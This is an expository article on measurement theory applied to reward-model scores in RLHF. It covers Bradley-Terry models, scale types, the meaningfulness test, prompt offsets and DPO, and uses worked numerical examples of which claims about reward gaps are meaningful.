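# Scale types and meaningful statements about learned reward scores

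## Reward scores, scale types and the test of meaningfulness

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response to that prompt and returns one number, the score. Developers of language models train it on judgments about which of two responses is better, then use its scores as a stand-in for those judgments. They use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that helped turn raw text predictors into chat assistants. People subtract scores, average them and plot them over time, as they do with other measurements. Measurement theory deals with whether the results of that arithmetic describe the responses or only the way somebody happened to number them. Psychologists, mathematicians and philosophers developed the field around quantities such as loudness, temperature and mass.

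### From pairwise judgments to a score

The notation r(x, y) denotes the score of response y to prompt x. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction, in which developers add to a language model a small linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected, with no target values for the scores.

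The link between labels and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and it assumes that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network can output any real number, negative ones included, so it is convenient to write each strength as p = e^r. The formula then becomes

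P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by 2 points wins with probability 0.88, and one that leads by 4 points wins with probability 0.98.

Training adjusts the network to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a loss, which for a single pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response is 2 points ahead, the loss is only 0.13 and there is little left to gain. If it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13 and the next update pushes the two scores towards the right order. The size of the gap depends on how much judges disagree. If three judges in four prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest where σ(gap) = 0.75, which puts the gap at ln 3, or about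 1.1 points. The formula uses only the difference between scores, and Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of reward scores is choosing among candidate responses. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N responses to one prompt, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling starts the same way, then fine-tunes the language model on the selected responses. With more than one prompt, it can select either the best response to each prompt or the best responses overall. Lambert illustrates both methods with invented scores for four responses to each of five prompts. Taking the best five overall selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, where the best response scores only 0.6.

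In reinforcement learning, the language model (the "policy") writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. One reward model can serve several purposes in a single project. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, first used a Skywork reward model to score the chosen and rejected responses in several preference datasets, and compared the datasets by the average gap between chosen and rejected scores. It then trained a policy against a reward model from the same family and, every five steps, checked the policy's score on a separate set of prompts as an outside diagnostic.

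Researchers also use reward scores to select training data. Filtering a dataset that spans many prompts requires comparing scores for responses to different prompts, as *Poolwise* (2026) points out. It proposes evaluating reward models by the quality of the responses they select from such a pool. Researchers also use average scores to report progress. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) reports scores for a small language model, OPT-350M, before and after two kinds of fine-tuning. On prompts that test helpfulness, the average score rises from −2.89 for the base model to −1.15 for the version that received both.

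These uses depend on different properties of the scores. Best-of-N sampling needs only the order of the scores within one prompt. A rise from −2.89 to −1.15 is a difference in averages over many prompts, and calling it large also depends on the size of a point. Measurement theory classifies such cases using terms that came out of an old argument about the loudness of sounds.

### Scale types

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. After seven years of debate, its members still disagreed. Their test case was the sone scale of loudness, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to devise. One member held that a law about the intensity of sensation is meaningless until somebody explains what it means to add sensations. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) answered that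 the disagreement was about the meaning of the word "measurement". In his account, measurement is assigning numerals to things according to rules, and different rules produce different types of scale. The types differ in how far one can change the numbers and still have them serve all the same purposes.

Temperature is the standard example of a measurement with two free choices, which temperature to call zero and how large to make a degree. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both but work equally well. The conversion C = (5/9)(F − 32) has the form ar + b, where a is the change of unit and b is the change of zero. Mass allows only a choice of unit, because its zero is fixed. Converting kilograms to pounds multiplies every number by about 2.2. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness allows far more freedom than either. It records which mineral scratches which, so any renumbering that keeps the order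 would work as well as the usual 1 to 10.

An admissible transformation is a change to the numbers of this harmless kind, and a scale's type is its class of admissible transformations. Stevens named four types: nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, a handbook chapter that formalized the subject, also describe absolute scales, such as counts, and the less familiar difference scale, which has a fixed unit but an arbitrary zero.

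| Scale type | Admissible transformations of r | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | any increasing function | Mohs hardness |
| Interval | ar + b, with a positive | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Difference | r + b | logarithm of a mass |
| Ratio | ar, with a positive | mass, length |
| Absolute | none except leaving r alone | number of people in a room |

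The logarithm of a mass shows how a difference scale can arise. Take objects of 1,000 grams and 10 grams. Their base-10 logarithms are 3 and 1. In kilograms the same objects have masses 1 and 0.01, with logarithms 0 and −2. Changing the unit of mass has subtracted 3 from both logarithms, and the gap of 2 between them has not moved. (The Bradley-Terry score r is likewise the logarithm of a strength p.)

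As the table goes from nominal to ordinal to interval, the class of admissible transformations shrinks and the numbers carry more information. Difference scales (a = 1) and ratio scales (b = 0) are both special cases of the interval scale, and neither contains the other. Stevens also listed the statistics one may compute on each type, allowing medians for ordinal scales, for example, but means only from interval scales upward. Statisticians have disputed these rules ever since.

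*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) argues that AI evaluation needs an explicit theory of measurement, and applies the typology to some familiar quantities. Leaderboard position is ordinal, since it shows that one model beats another but not by how much. Training time, energy use and parameter counts are ratio quantities. A capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models for test results, would be an interval quantity, because its zero is arbitrary.

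### Where a scale type comes from

Stevens proposed identifying a scale's type by transforming its values and checking whether this does any harm. If adding a constant does no harm, the scale is not a ratio scale. If squaring or cubing the values also does no harm, it is not even an interval scale. This test is sensible, but it requires a standard for "harm" that cannot be found in the numbers themselves. The list 1, 2, 3 could be masses in kilograms, places in a race or bus routes. Suppes and Zinnes insist that someone who knows only the assigned numbers cannot determine their scale type. One must also know which facts about the objects the numbers are meant to represent.

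Their way of supplying those facts became the core of the representational theory of measurement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes as the most influential mathematical theory of measurement to date. The theory starts with an empirical structure, which is a set of objects and the relations that observers can establish among them, such as a set of stones and the relation "lighter than", established with a balance. A numerical structure consists of numbers and relations such as "less than". A scale is a mapping f from the empirical structure to the numerical one that preserves the relations, so stone a is lighter than stone b exactly when f(a) is less than f(b). Mathematicians call such a mapping a homomorphism. It can give two different stones the same number, but only if they balance.

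Such a mapping does not always exist. Suppose a judge compares three responses to one prompt and prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No three numbers can reproduce that pattern, because if the first number is greater than the second and the second is greater than the third, the third cannot be greater than the first. A representation theorem states which conditions on the empirical structure guarantee that a mapping exists.

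If the judge's preferences form a proper ranking, many mappings from responses to numbers will represent it. The numbers 1, 2, 3 represent a ranking of three responses, and so do −5, 0 and 289. A uniqueness theorem describes how these mappings are related, and that relation is the scale type. When the preferences give only a ranking, any increasing function turns one valid mapping into another, so the scale is ordinal.

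Knowing more about the objects narrows the choice of numbers. With a balance, one can also put two stones together in one pan, and it is natural to require that the number for the pair be the sum of the numbers for the two stones. Suppose two equal stones together balance a third, and their numbers are 1, 1 and 2. Squaring gives 1, 1 and 4, which preserves the order but not the sum. Adding 5 gives 6, 6 and 7, which does not preserve the sum either. Multiplying by 2.2 gives 2.2, 2.2 and 4.4, which preserves both. Given enough stones, multiplying by a positive constant is the only change that always preserves sums, which is why mass has a ratio scale.

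Suppes and Zinnes draw two consequences. First, a scale is an interval scale if all the mappings that work are linear transformations of each other, whatever observations lie behind it, so nobody has to settle whether the intervals are "really" equal. Second, the scale type depends on how numbers are used to represent the observations, as well as on the observations themselves. Someone could represent the combining of stones by multiplication instead of addition, replacing each mass m with e^m. The facts about the stones would be the same, but a change of unit would now raise every number to a power. The two ways of writing the Bradley-Terry model, with strengths p or with scores r, are related in the same way.

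That model is one of the chapter's examples. Suppes and Zinnes class it as derived measurement, which starts from existing numbers, in this case the frequency with which judges prefer each item to each other item. The problem of existence arises again, because there may be no strengths that reproduce these frequencies. Suppose item A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four. Under the model, A is three times as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C, so A must be nine times as strong as C and beat it nine times in ten. If judges prefer A to C only six times in ten, no set of strengths reproduces all three frequencies, and a fitted model can only approximate them.

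### The test of meaningfulness

Suppes and Zinnes's Definition 33 calls a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the measurements in it. This test rules out claims that merely reflect how the numbers were assigned.

If the maximum temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and 110 today, the statement that the ratio of today's maximum to yesterday's is 1.10 is true. In Celsius, the same maxima are 37.8 and 43.3, so the ratio is 1.15 and the statement is false. Because its truth depends on the temperature scale used, the statement is meaningless in the technical sense, though anyone can understand it.

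The other statement concerns three days in a row: the difference between yesterday's and today's maximum, divided by the difference between today's and tomorrow's, is 0.95. With Fahrenheit readings of 60, 79 and 99, the calculation is

(60 − 79) / (79 − 99) = (−19) / (−20) = 0.95.

In Celsius the readings are about 15.6, 26.1 and 37.2, and the ratio is again 0.95. A line of algebra shows why the two cases differ. If every temperature t becomes at + b, a ratio of temperatures becomes (at1 + b) / (at2 + b), and b stays in the way. In a ratio of differences, b cancels within each difference and a then cancels between them:

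[(at1 + b) − (at2 + b)] / [(at2 + b) − (at3 + b)] = (t1 − t2) / (t2 − t3).

As the pair also shows, a single counterexample is enough to prove a statement meaningless, but proving it meaningful requires an argument that covers all admissible transformations.

Naming the scale, as in "the ratio in degrees Fahrenheit is 1.10", makes the first statement definitely true or false. Suppes and Zinnes accept this, but they add that the statement then describes the weather only relative to an arbitrary choice of scale. If the choice were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment could tell the Fahrenheit scale from the Celsius scale, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd. Meaningful statements can still be false, and Suppes and Zinnes allow that invariance may be necessary for meaningfulness without being sufficient. In classical mechanics, for example, one might also require that a statement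 remain true or remain false after a change to a steadily moving coordinate system.

The definition of meaningfulness applies to a whole statement and not to the arithmetic inside it, so it does not support the rules about operations that people often draw from it, such as "never add values on an interval scale". Some statements that add interval-scale values are meaningless. Suppose the maximum temperatures on three days are 1, 2 and 2 degrees. The claim that the first two add up to more than the third is true, but if the zero shifts by one degree, the readings become 0, 1 and 1 and the claim is false. The claim that January's mean maximum was higher than February's also involves addition, but it is meaningful. Under at + b, each mean becomes a times the old mean plus b, so their order does not change. A statement about sums on a ratio scale can also be meaningless. It is meaningful to say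 that the masses of two objects add up to more than the mass of a third, but not that they add up to more than the square of the third mass, because a change of unit multiplies one side by a and the other by a².

The same statement can also be meaningful on one type of scale and meaningless on another. Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, retells an example from the measurement theorist F. S. Roberts in which raters place the members of two groups in five ordered categories. Scored from 1 to 5, the first group gets 4, 4 and 4 and the second gets 5, 4 and 1, so the first group has the higher mean, 4 against 3.33. If the categories are merely ordinal, any increasing set of numbers is as good as 1 to 5. Roberts picks 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200, which gives the second group the higher mean, 101 against 100. Comparing means is therefore meaningless for these ratings, even though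 the same calculation is meaningful for temperatures.

Suppes and Zinnes define meaningfulness without referring to physical operations. They reject the view that a meaningful statement may use only mathematical operations that have a known physical counterpart. Another view allows all of arithmetic wherever physical addition exists. Whether it is meaningful to add height to weight also depends on their scale types. "Height plus weight is the same for everyone in this group" is meaningless because each quantity has its own free unit, so switching from kilograms to pounds while keeping centimetres can make a true statement false. If both quantities had difference scales, changing the zero of either would shift everyone's total by the same amount, and the statement would be meaningful.

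When a statement uses two separate sets of measurements, as in the height-and-weight case, each set can undergo any admissible transformation independently of the other. The statement is meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under every combination of these transformations.

### Four scores

A small example illustrates most of the claims people make about reward scores. Two systems, A and B, each answer the same two prompts, and one reward model scores the four responses.

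| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A's response to prompt 1 leads B's by a reward gap (the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt) of 2.0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would prefer A's response with probability 0.88. On prompt 2, B leads by 1.0, for a probability of 0.73. People draw other conclusions from these scores too. A's score on prompt 1 is three times B's, and A's lead there is twice B's lead on prompt 2. A averages 1.75 and B averages 1.25, so A looks like the better system, but each system scores higher on one prompt, so A's win rate is 50 percent. A filter that keeps the two highest scores in the table would retain A's response to prompt 1 and B's response to prompt 2, and so would a filter that keeps every score above 1.2.

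The arithmetic is correct in every case. By Definition 33, such a claim describes the responses only if it remains true for every other set of four numbers that represents the same judgments equally well. Which sets qualify depends on what pairwise comparisons can determine.

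## What pairwise comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose judges compare every pair of several responses to one prompt so many times that each response's share of wins settles at an exact probability. No real preference dataset comes close to this. The idealization is useful because anything left undetermined here will stay undetermined however many comparisons of the same kind a developer collects.

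### When a Bradley-Terry scale exists

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that A beats B (the probability of a win divided by the probability of a loss) equal A's strength divided by B's. Ratios of strengths multiply along a chain, so the odds must do so too:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C).

Suppes and Zinnes call this the multiplication condition. They prove that a set of choice probabilities, all strictly between 0 and 1, can be represented by strengths if and only if the condition holds for every three items. In terms of scores, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

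This condition is demanding. Four responses form six pairs, each with its own choice probability, but three gaps are enough to place all four scores relative to each other. The other three probabilities must then match the model's predictions. With ten responses, nine gaps must account for 45 probabilities.

The proof also shows how to build the scale. We give any one response any positive strength, then multiply that number by each other response's odds of beating it to get the other strengths. In the previous section's example, where the model requires A to beat C nine times in ten, a strength of 1 for C gives 3 for B and 9 for A. These strengths also give the correct probability that A beats B, 9 / (9 + 3) or three quarters, although we didn't use it to calculate them.

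When the condition fails, as it did when A beat C only six times in ten, no such scale exists, so there is no scale type to determine. Training still produces scores, but they depend on which pairs the developer collected. Training on A–B and B–C pairs puts A 2.2 points above C, while training on A–C pairs puts it 0.4 points above.

### One set of probabilities, several scale types

If the condition holds, the recipe leaves open only the strength of the starting response. Starting C at 2 instead of 1 doubles every strength, from 1, 3 and 9 to 2, 6 and 18, so strengths form a ratio scale. Their logarithms, the reward scores, all rise by the same amount, from 0, 1.1 and 2.2 to 0.7, 1.8 and 2.9, so the scores form a difference scale.

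A difference scale has a fixed unit, which here comes from the formula σ(r1 − r2). Because the formula contains no adjustable number, one extra point of reward always multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.72. The formula could equally be σ((r1 − r2)/s), where the noise parameter s sets how large a gap in scores judges need before they agree. If s is free, doubling it along with all the scores leaves every probability the same, so the same choices by the judges now give an interval scale.

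Suppes and Zinnes study this kind of variation systematically. They call choice probabilities that satisfy the multiplication condition a Bradley-Terry-Luce system, after R. Duncan Luce, who built a general theory of choice on the same formula. They write the formula in six ways and prove a uniqueness theorem for each. They do the same for an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which a judge's impression of an item varies between occasions along a bell curve. In Thurstone's Case V, all the bell curves have the same standard deviation s, and the cumulative normal curve N replaces σ.

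| Probability that a beats b | Free parameter | Scale type |
|---|---|---|
| v_a / (v_a + v_b), with v positive | none | ratio |
| v_a^k / (v_a^k + v_b^k), with v positive | k | log interval: v may become αv^β |
| (v_a + k) / (v_a + v_b + 2k) | k | interval |
| σ(r_a − r_b) | none | difference |
| N((r_a − r_b) / (√2 s)) | s | interval |
| N((r_a − r_b) / (√2 s)), with s fixed in advance | none | difference |

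The log interval scale in the second row again comes from the noise parameter. Taking logarithms of αv^β gives β log v + log α, which is an interval transformation of the score. Here k corresponds to 1/s.

Suppes and Zinnes conclude that only computational convenience can decide objectively among the formulas for a Bradley-Terry-Luce system, so nobody can claim that either a ratio scale or a difference scale is the one correct scale for it. The statement "reward scores form a difference scale" is therefore about the scores together with a chosen formula. Some formulas are still more sensible than others. Suppes and Zinnes also argue that there should be strong psychological reasons for including a parameter the mathematics does not need, because otherwise one could add parameters indefinitely.

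For reward models, s has a psychological explanation, which is that people disagree. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain that the usual formula assumes each response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator is assumed to add a personal bias to the utility of each of the two responses and pick the one with the larger total. The formula also assumes that the difference between the two biases follows the standard logistic distribution across annotators. A Gaussian distribution would give Thurstone's curve instead. They remark that the spread of this difference can be absorbed into the utilities, which is what the usual formula does. The standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of 1.81, so one point of reward is a little over half a standard deviation of annotator disagreement.

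Comparison data are only weak evidence about which curve is right. If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C equally often, the logistic curve predicts that A beats C with probability 0.900 and the normal curve predicts 0.911. Even with the first two probabilities known exactly, telling these predictions apart would take nearly 3,000 judgments of A against C. But the two curves do not give equivalent scores, because no change of zero and unit turns one set into the other. When a choice probability rises from 0.75 to 0.982, the gap between logistic scores grows from 1.10 to 4.00, a factor of 3.6, while the gap between normal scores grows by a factor of only 3.1.

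Suppes and Zinnes also consider monotone systems, which assume only that a higher choice probability goes with a larger gap. Given a rich enough supply of items, that assumption alone yields an interval scale, so the exact curve need not be known as long as it is the same for every pair. The scale is weaker than an interval scale if the noise varies from item to item. In their example, three items have means of 1, 2 and 5 and variances of 1, 2 and 3. Means of 1, 2 and 6 produce the same choice probabilities if the variances change to about 0.18, 2.82 and 6.07. The second gap is then four times the first instead of three times, whereas an interval scale would fix that ratio.

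### Every prompt has its own zero

Everything so far concerned a single prompt. A reward model trains on thousands, and almost all of its training pairs consist of two responses to the same prompt. Take any function c(x) that assigns a constant to each prompt, and add that constant to the scores of all responses to the prompt. The gap that enters the loss is now

[r(x, y1) + c(x)] − [r(x, y2) + c(x)] = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

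Adding a constant c(x), the prompt offset, to the reward of every response to a prompt x does not change the loss on any pair, because the constant cancels when two rewards are subtracted. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states this as a proposition about Bradley-Terry probabilities and concludes that the zero of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt separately.

If the training labels favor A on the first prompt and B on the second, the four scores from the previous section give losses of 0.13 and 0.31. Adding 5 to both scores on the second prompt raises them from 0.5 and 1.5 to 5.5 and 6.5 but changes neither loss. It also doesn't change the ranking of responses to either prompt or the pairwise accuracy, a common evaluation metric that measures the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Two reward models can therefore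 produce all the same within-prompt rankings and predicted probabilities but differ by any amount in the score gap between responses to different prompts.

Each prompt's scores can be shifted by a different constant, so none of the standard scale types fits them. A difference scale permits only one shift for the whole set of numbers. The scores are more like a survey of shelf heights in many buildings, in which each surveyor measured in centimetres from the local floor and nobody recorded the floors' elevations. One can compare the spacing of shelves between buildings, but cannot work out which of two shelves in different buildings is higher above sea level.

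In general, the comparisons form a diagram with a point for each response and a line between any two responses that a judge has compared. If a chain of lines connects two responses, adding up the gaps along the chain gives the gap between them. If no chain connects them, they have no common zero, and the gap between them can be any number. The data therefore leave one free constant for each connected piece of the diagram. With comparisons only within prompts, there are at least as many pieces as prompts, and there may be more. For example, if a prompt has four responses and judges compared only the first with the second and the third with the fourth, the comparisons do not determine which of the four is best.

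With a finite number of judgments, unique scores require slightly more than connection in this sense. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) recalls a classical condition from 1957 for a fixed list of items. The best-fitting scores are unique up to one additive constant if the comparison graph is strongly connected, meaning that every item can be reached from every other by steps from a winner to an item it beat. A graph containing a response that has won its only comparison does not meet this condition. Widening the gap between that response and the one it beat from 5 points to 10 reduces the loss on their comparison from 0.007 to 0.00005. The fit keeps improving as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best.

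Sun and colleagues show how far reward modeling is from the setting of the classical theory. In the Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare the answers of competing language models, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model on average. A typical preference dataset contains N responses and only N/2 comparisons, because each response is compared once, with one other response. The arena's comparisons therefore link its models into a dense network, while the dataset's responses remain in separate pairs. If the classical model is fitted directly to such a dataset, each pair has its own arbitrary zero, and the estimated score difference within the pair is infinite because one response won the only comparison.

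### How a shared network fills in the offsets

Trained reward models give every response a definite, finite score because the network computes all the scores with the same parameters. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the finite gaps between scores largely to the smoothness of neural networks. A network that gives similar scores to similar responses cannot widen one gap without affecting others, including those for pairs where the label went the opposite way. The network therefore recovers some information about the size of gaps, even though each pair appears only once in the training data.

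The source of the offsets is easy to see when the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, a case that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) consider in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. The loss then depends only on the differences between the two responses' features. Suppose one feature is the length of the prompt. Both responses have the same value for it, so it drops out of every difference, and the loss is the same whatever weight the feature has. If the weight starts at 0.01, training on the loss leaves it there, and a prompt of 2,000 words gets an offset of 20 points. If the developer adds weight decay, a form of regularization that pulls all weights towards zero, the offset shrinks. Neither the original offset nor the smaller one reflects anything a judge did. Liu, Shi and Sun advise either imposing a normalization constraint or interpreting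 the scores only through the comparisons and rankings they imply.

In a deep network, features of the prompt and of the response mix, so fitting the gaps during training also shifts the offsets. The offsets may therefore carry some information. Suppose a network has learned from many prompts that correct answers score about 3 points higher than incorrect ones. Given a new prompt with two correct answers, it scores both high. No judge compared a correct answer to one prompt with an incorrect answer to another, but the generalization seems reasonable, and the resulting score difference between prompts seems to carry some information.

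This content, however, comes from an assumption about which functions the network can compute. If the score were a function of correctness alone, the within-prompt comparisons would determine it up to one constant for all prompts. Real reward models also take the prompt as input. A second network that gives correct answers 3 points on easy prompts and −40 on hard ones, with incorrect answers 3 points lower in each case, has the same loss as the first. A preference for the first network may be sound, but the comparisons do not support it. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly say that scores are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If annotators compared poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. The size of the offsets between prompts in released models is an empirical question,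 which the section on thresholds covers.

### Five cases

The scale type of a reward model therefore depends on which comparisons the data contain, the assumptions about the judges' noise, and what the score is meant to represent. Five combinations of these cover most practical claims. The original scores are 3.0 for A and 1.0 for B on the first prompt, and 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B on the second. For each case, the last column lists the four scores in that order after one admissible change.

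| Case | Admissible changes | The four scores after one such change |
|---|---|---|
| Single shift | r + b | 13.0, 11.0; 10.5, 11.5 |
| Prompt offsets | r + c(x) | 3.0, 1.0; 5.5, 6.5 |
| Offsets with a common rescaling | ar + c(x), with a positive | 6.0, 2.0; 6.0, 8.0 |
| Separate units | a(x)r + c(x), with every a(x) positive | 3.0, 1.0; 7.0, 11.0 |
| Order only | any increasing function for each prompt | 900, 1.0; 0.0, 0.1 |

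Leaving only a **single shift** undetermined requires the Bradley-Terry formula, with its fixed logistic curve, and something that links the prompts. The link can be data, such as comparisons between responses to different prompts, or an assumption about the form of the score, as in the correctness example. Chatbot Arena scores fall under this case because comparisons connect all the models, directly or indirectly.

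Standard training supports the **prompt offsets** case if the Bradley-Terry formula is taken literally. Judges compare responses only within prompts, the same logistic curve applies to every prompt, and the data are rich enough to determine the choice probabilities. A one-point gap between two responses to the same prompt then always means odds of 2.72 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring response.

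**Offsets with a common rescaling** arise when we assume that judges are equally noisy on every prompt but treat the amount of noise as unknown or as a matter of convention. This corresponds to leaving the parameter s free, or the standard deviation in Thurstone's Case V. The meaning of one point is then undetermined but the same on every prompt, so the scores still have a common unit.

**Separate units** drops the assumption that scores on different prompts share a unit. Suppose nearly everyone agrees about which of two arithmetic answers is better, because one of them is wrong, while tastes in poetry differ. If the noise parameter s(x) has an unknown value for each prompt x, a 75 percent preference on a poetry prompt could reflect a small difference in quality and consistent judges, or a large difference and erratic judges.

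Comparison data cannot distinguish this case from the case of prompt offsets, because dividing the scores on each prompt by s(x) always gives a Bradley-Terry model with the ordinary curve and exactly the same fit. Whether the scores have a common unit across prompts therefore depends on what they are meant to represent. If they represent how reliably judges prefer one response to another, the common unit is the logarithm of the odds. Using them to represent how much better a response is, as distinct from how much people agree about it, requires an assumption about s(x) that comparisons cannot test.

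**Order only** assumes that the better response wins more than half the time, but assumes nothing about how that probability depends on the gap in scores. It also covers judges who always pick the better response, since they give the same label for a tiny improvement as for an enormous one. With two responses to a prompt, this case is no different from separate units, because a shift and a rescaling can turn any two scores into any other two in the same order. The cases differ once there are three responses. If these score 0, 1 and 3, a shift and a rescaling always leave the middle score a third of the way up, while an increasing function can put it anywhere between the other two. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best response only needs to get the order right, and they propose training ordinary classifiers as an alternative to using the Bradley-Terry loss.

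Each case in the table permits all the changes that the case above it permits, and some more. A claim that is meaningful in one case is therefore also meaningful in every case above it.

### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

People do more with rewards than make statements about them, and the test extends to those uses. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, developed a general version for reinforcement learning. They treat a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns the data that R would produce, given unlimited samples. Two reward functions with f(R1) = f(R2) are indistinguishable, and a learning algorithm could end with either. An application is another function, g, such as the one that takes a reward function and returns the best policy for it. The application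 tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2).

If g returns the truth value of a numerical statement, this is very nearly Suppes and Zinnes's definition of meaningfulness. The admissible transformations are the changes to R that do not change f(R).

Skalse and colleagues' results concern agents that act over many steps, where each step has a reward and a judge compares whole trajectories by their total (discounted) reward. If judges choose with Bradley-Terry noise of a known size and may compare any fragments of behavior, including a single step against an empty fragment, the data determine the reward of every possible step. The empty fragment has a total of zero by definition, so comparisons with it fix the zero point. If judges compare only full trajectories from starting states, one constant remains free in the totals, as in the single-shift case. Judges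 who never make mistakes provide less information than noisy ones, because their choices give only the order of the totals, whereas the frequency of errors under Bradley-Terry noise shows how far apart two totals are. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, and that real judges are unlikely to fit the assumed form perfectly.

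A language model fits this picture if the prompt is the starting state and each token (a word or piece of a word) is a step. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) studies that version. A method called potential-based shaping can move reward between tokens. It assigns each partial text a number Φ and adds to each step's reward the value of Φ after the step minus its value before. Over a whole response the intermediate values cancel, so if finished responses have Φ = 0, the total changes only by −Φ(prompt). This is a prompt offset, which is the same for every response to the prompt, so judges who compare complete responses to that prompt can't detect it. Their comparisons therefore determine even less about the rewards of single tokens than about the score of a response.

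Whether a use tolerates prompt offsets depends on the use, and for the main one the answer is favorable. Developers usually train a policy to earn a high reward while paying a penalty, with weight β, for departing from a reference model. For each prompt, the best policy under this objective is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the rewards multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), so the policy does not change.

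This fact underlies direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt alone. Equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities and the same best policy. The central theorem adds that every equivalence class contains exactly one reward of the form

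β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Subtracting β log Z(x) from every score turns any reward function in a class into the member with the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). DPO can then put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train π directly. The restriction does not reduce what the model can represent, since each class keeps one member. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) similarly uses, in its theoretical analysis, a set of reward functions in which no two have the same score gaps between responses to the same prompt. The true reward may be missing from the set, but the set contains a version that differs from it only by an offset for each prompt and therefore generates the same preferences.

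DPO sets a zero for the scores, but its position depends on the reference model. Suppose the four scores cover the only two possible responses to each prompt, the reference model gives each response a probability of one half, and β is 1. Then log Z is 2.43 for the first prompt and 1.12 for the second. Subtracting it gives scores of 0.57 and −1.43 on the first prompt and −0.62 and 0.38 on the second. The gaps are still 2.0 and 1.0. If the reference model had given A's response to the first prompt a probability of 0.9, the scores on that prompt would have been 0.09 and −1.91, even though the judges' preferences are the same.

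The wider ambiguities can change the best policy. Under a common rescaling, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β. Developers tune β anyway, so this matters little in practice, but a value of β is meaningful only for a particular reward model. Separate units for each prompt are harder to deal with because the same β applies to all prompts. With β equal to 1 and the even reference model, the best policy gives B's response to the second prompt a probability of 0.73. Multiplying the scores on that prompt by 4 raises the probability to 0.98 and leaves the policy on the first prompt unchanged. If the comparisons determine only the order of the scores, they establish that the policy should favor B's response more than the reference model does, but not by how much.

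## Reward gaps and ratios

In the four-score table, system A's response to the first prompt scores 3.0 and system B's scores 1.0. On the second prompt, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1.5. Similar-sounding claims about these numbers can require very different assumptions. The verdicts below use the five cases from the previous section.

| Claim | Cases in which it is meaningful |
|---|---|
| A's response to prompt 1 scores higher than B's | all five |
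| A leads on prompt 1 by 2 points | single shift, prompt offsets |
| A's lead on prompt 1 is larger than B's lead on prompt 2 | single shift, prompt offsets, common rescaling |
| A's lead on prompt 1 is twice B's lead on prompt 2 | the same three |
| Of three responses to one prompt, the first leads the second by twice as much as the second leads the third | all except order only |
| A's score on prompt 1 is three times B's | none |
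| A's score on prompt 1 is positive | none |

### Gaps

If the logistic formula sets the unit, a reward gap of 2 means that the odds of the higher-scoring response being preferred are e², or about 7.4 to 1 (a probability of 0.88). Adding an offset to every score for a prompt doesn't change the gap, but if the formula has a free noise parameter, rescaling can turn the 2 into a 4 without changing the odds. An engineer who divides all the scores by 10 to keep them small also changes the unit. A gap of 0.2 then means odds of 7.4 to 1, and a reader who doesn't know about the division will mistake it for a near tie.

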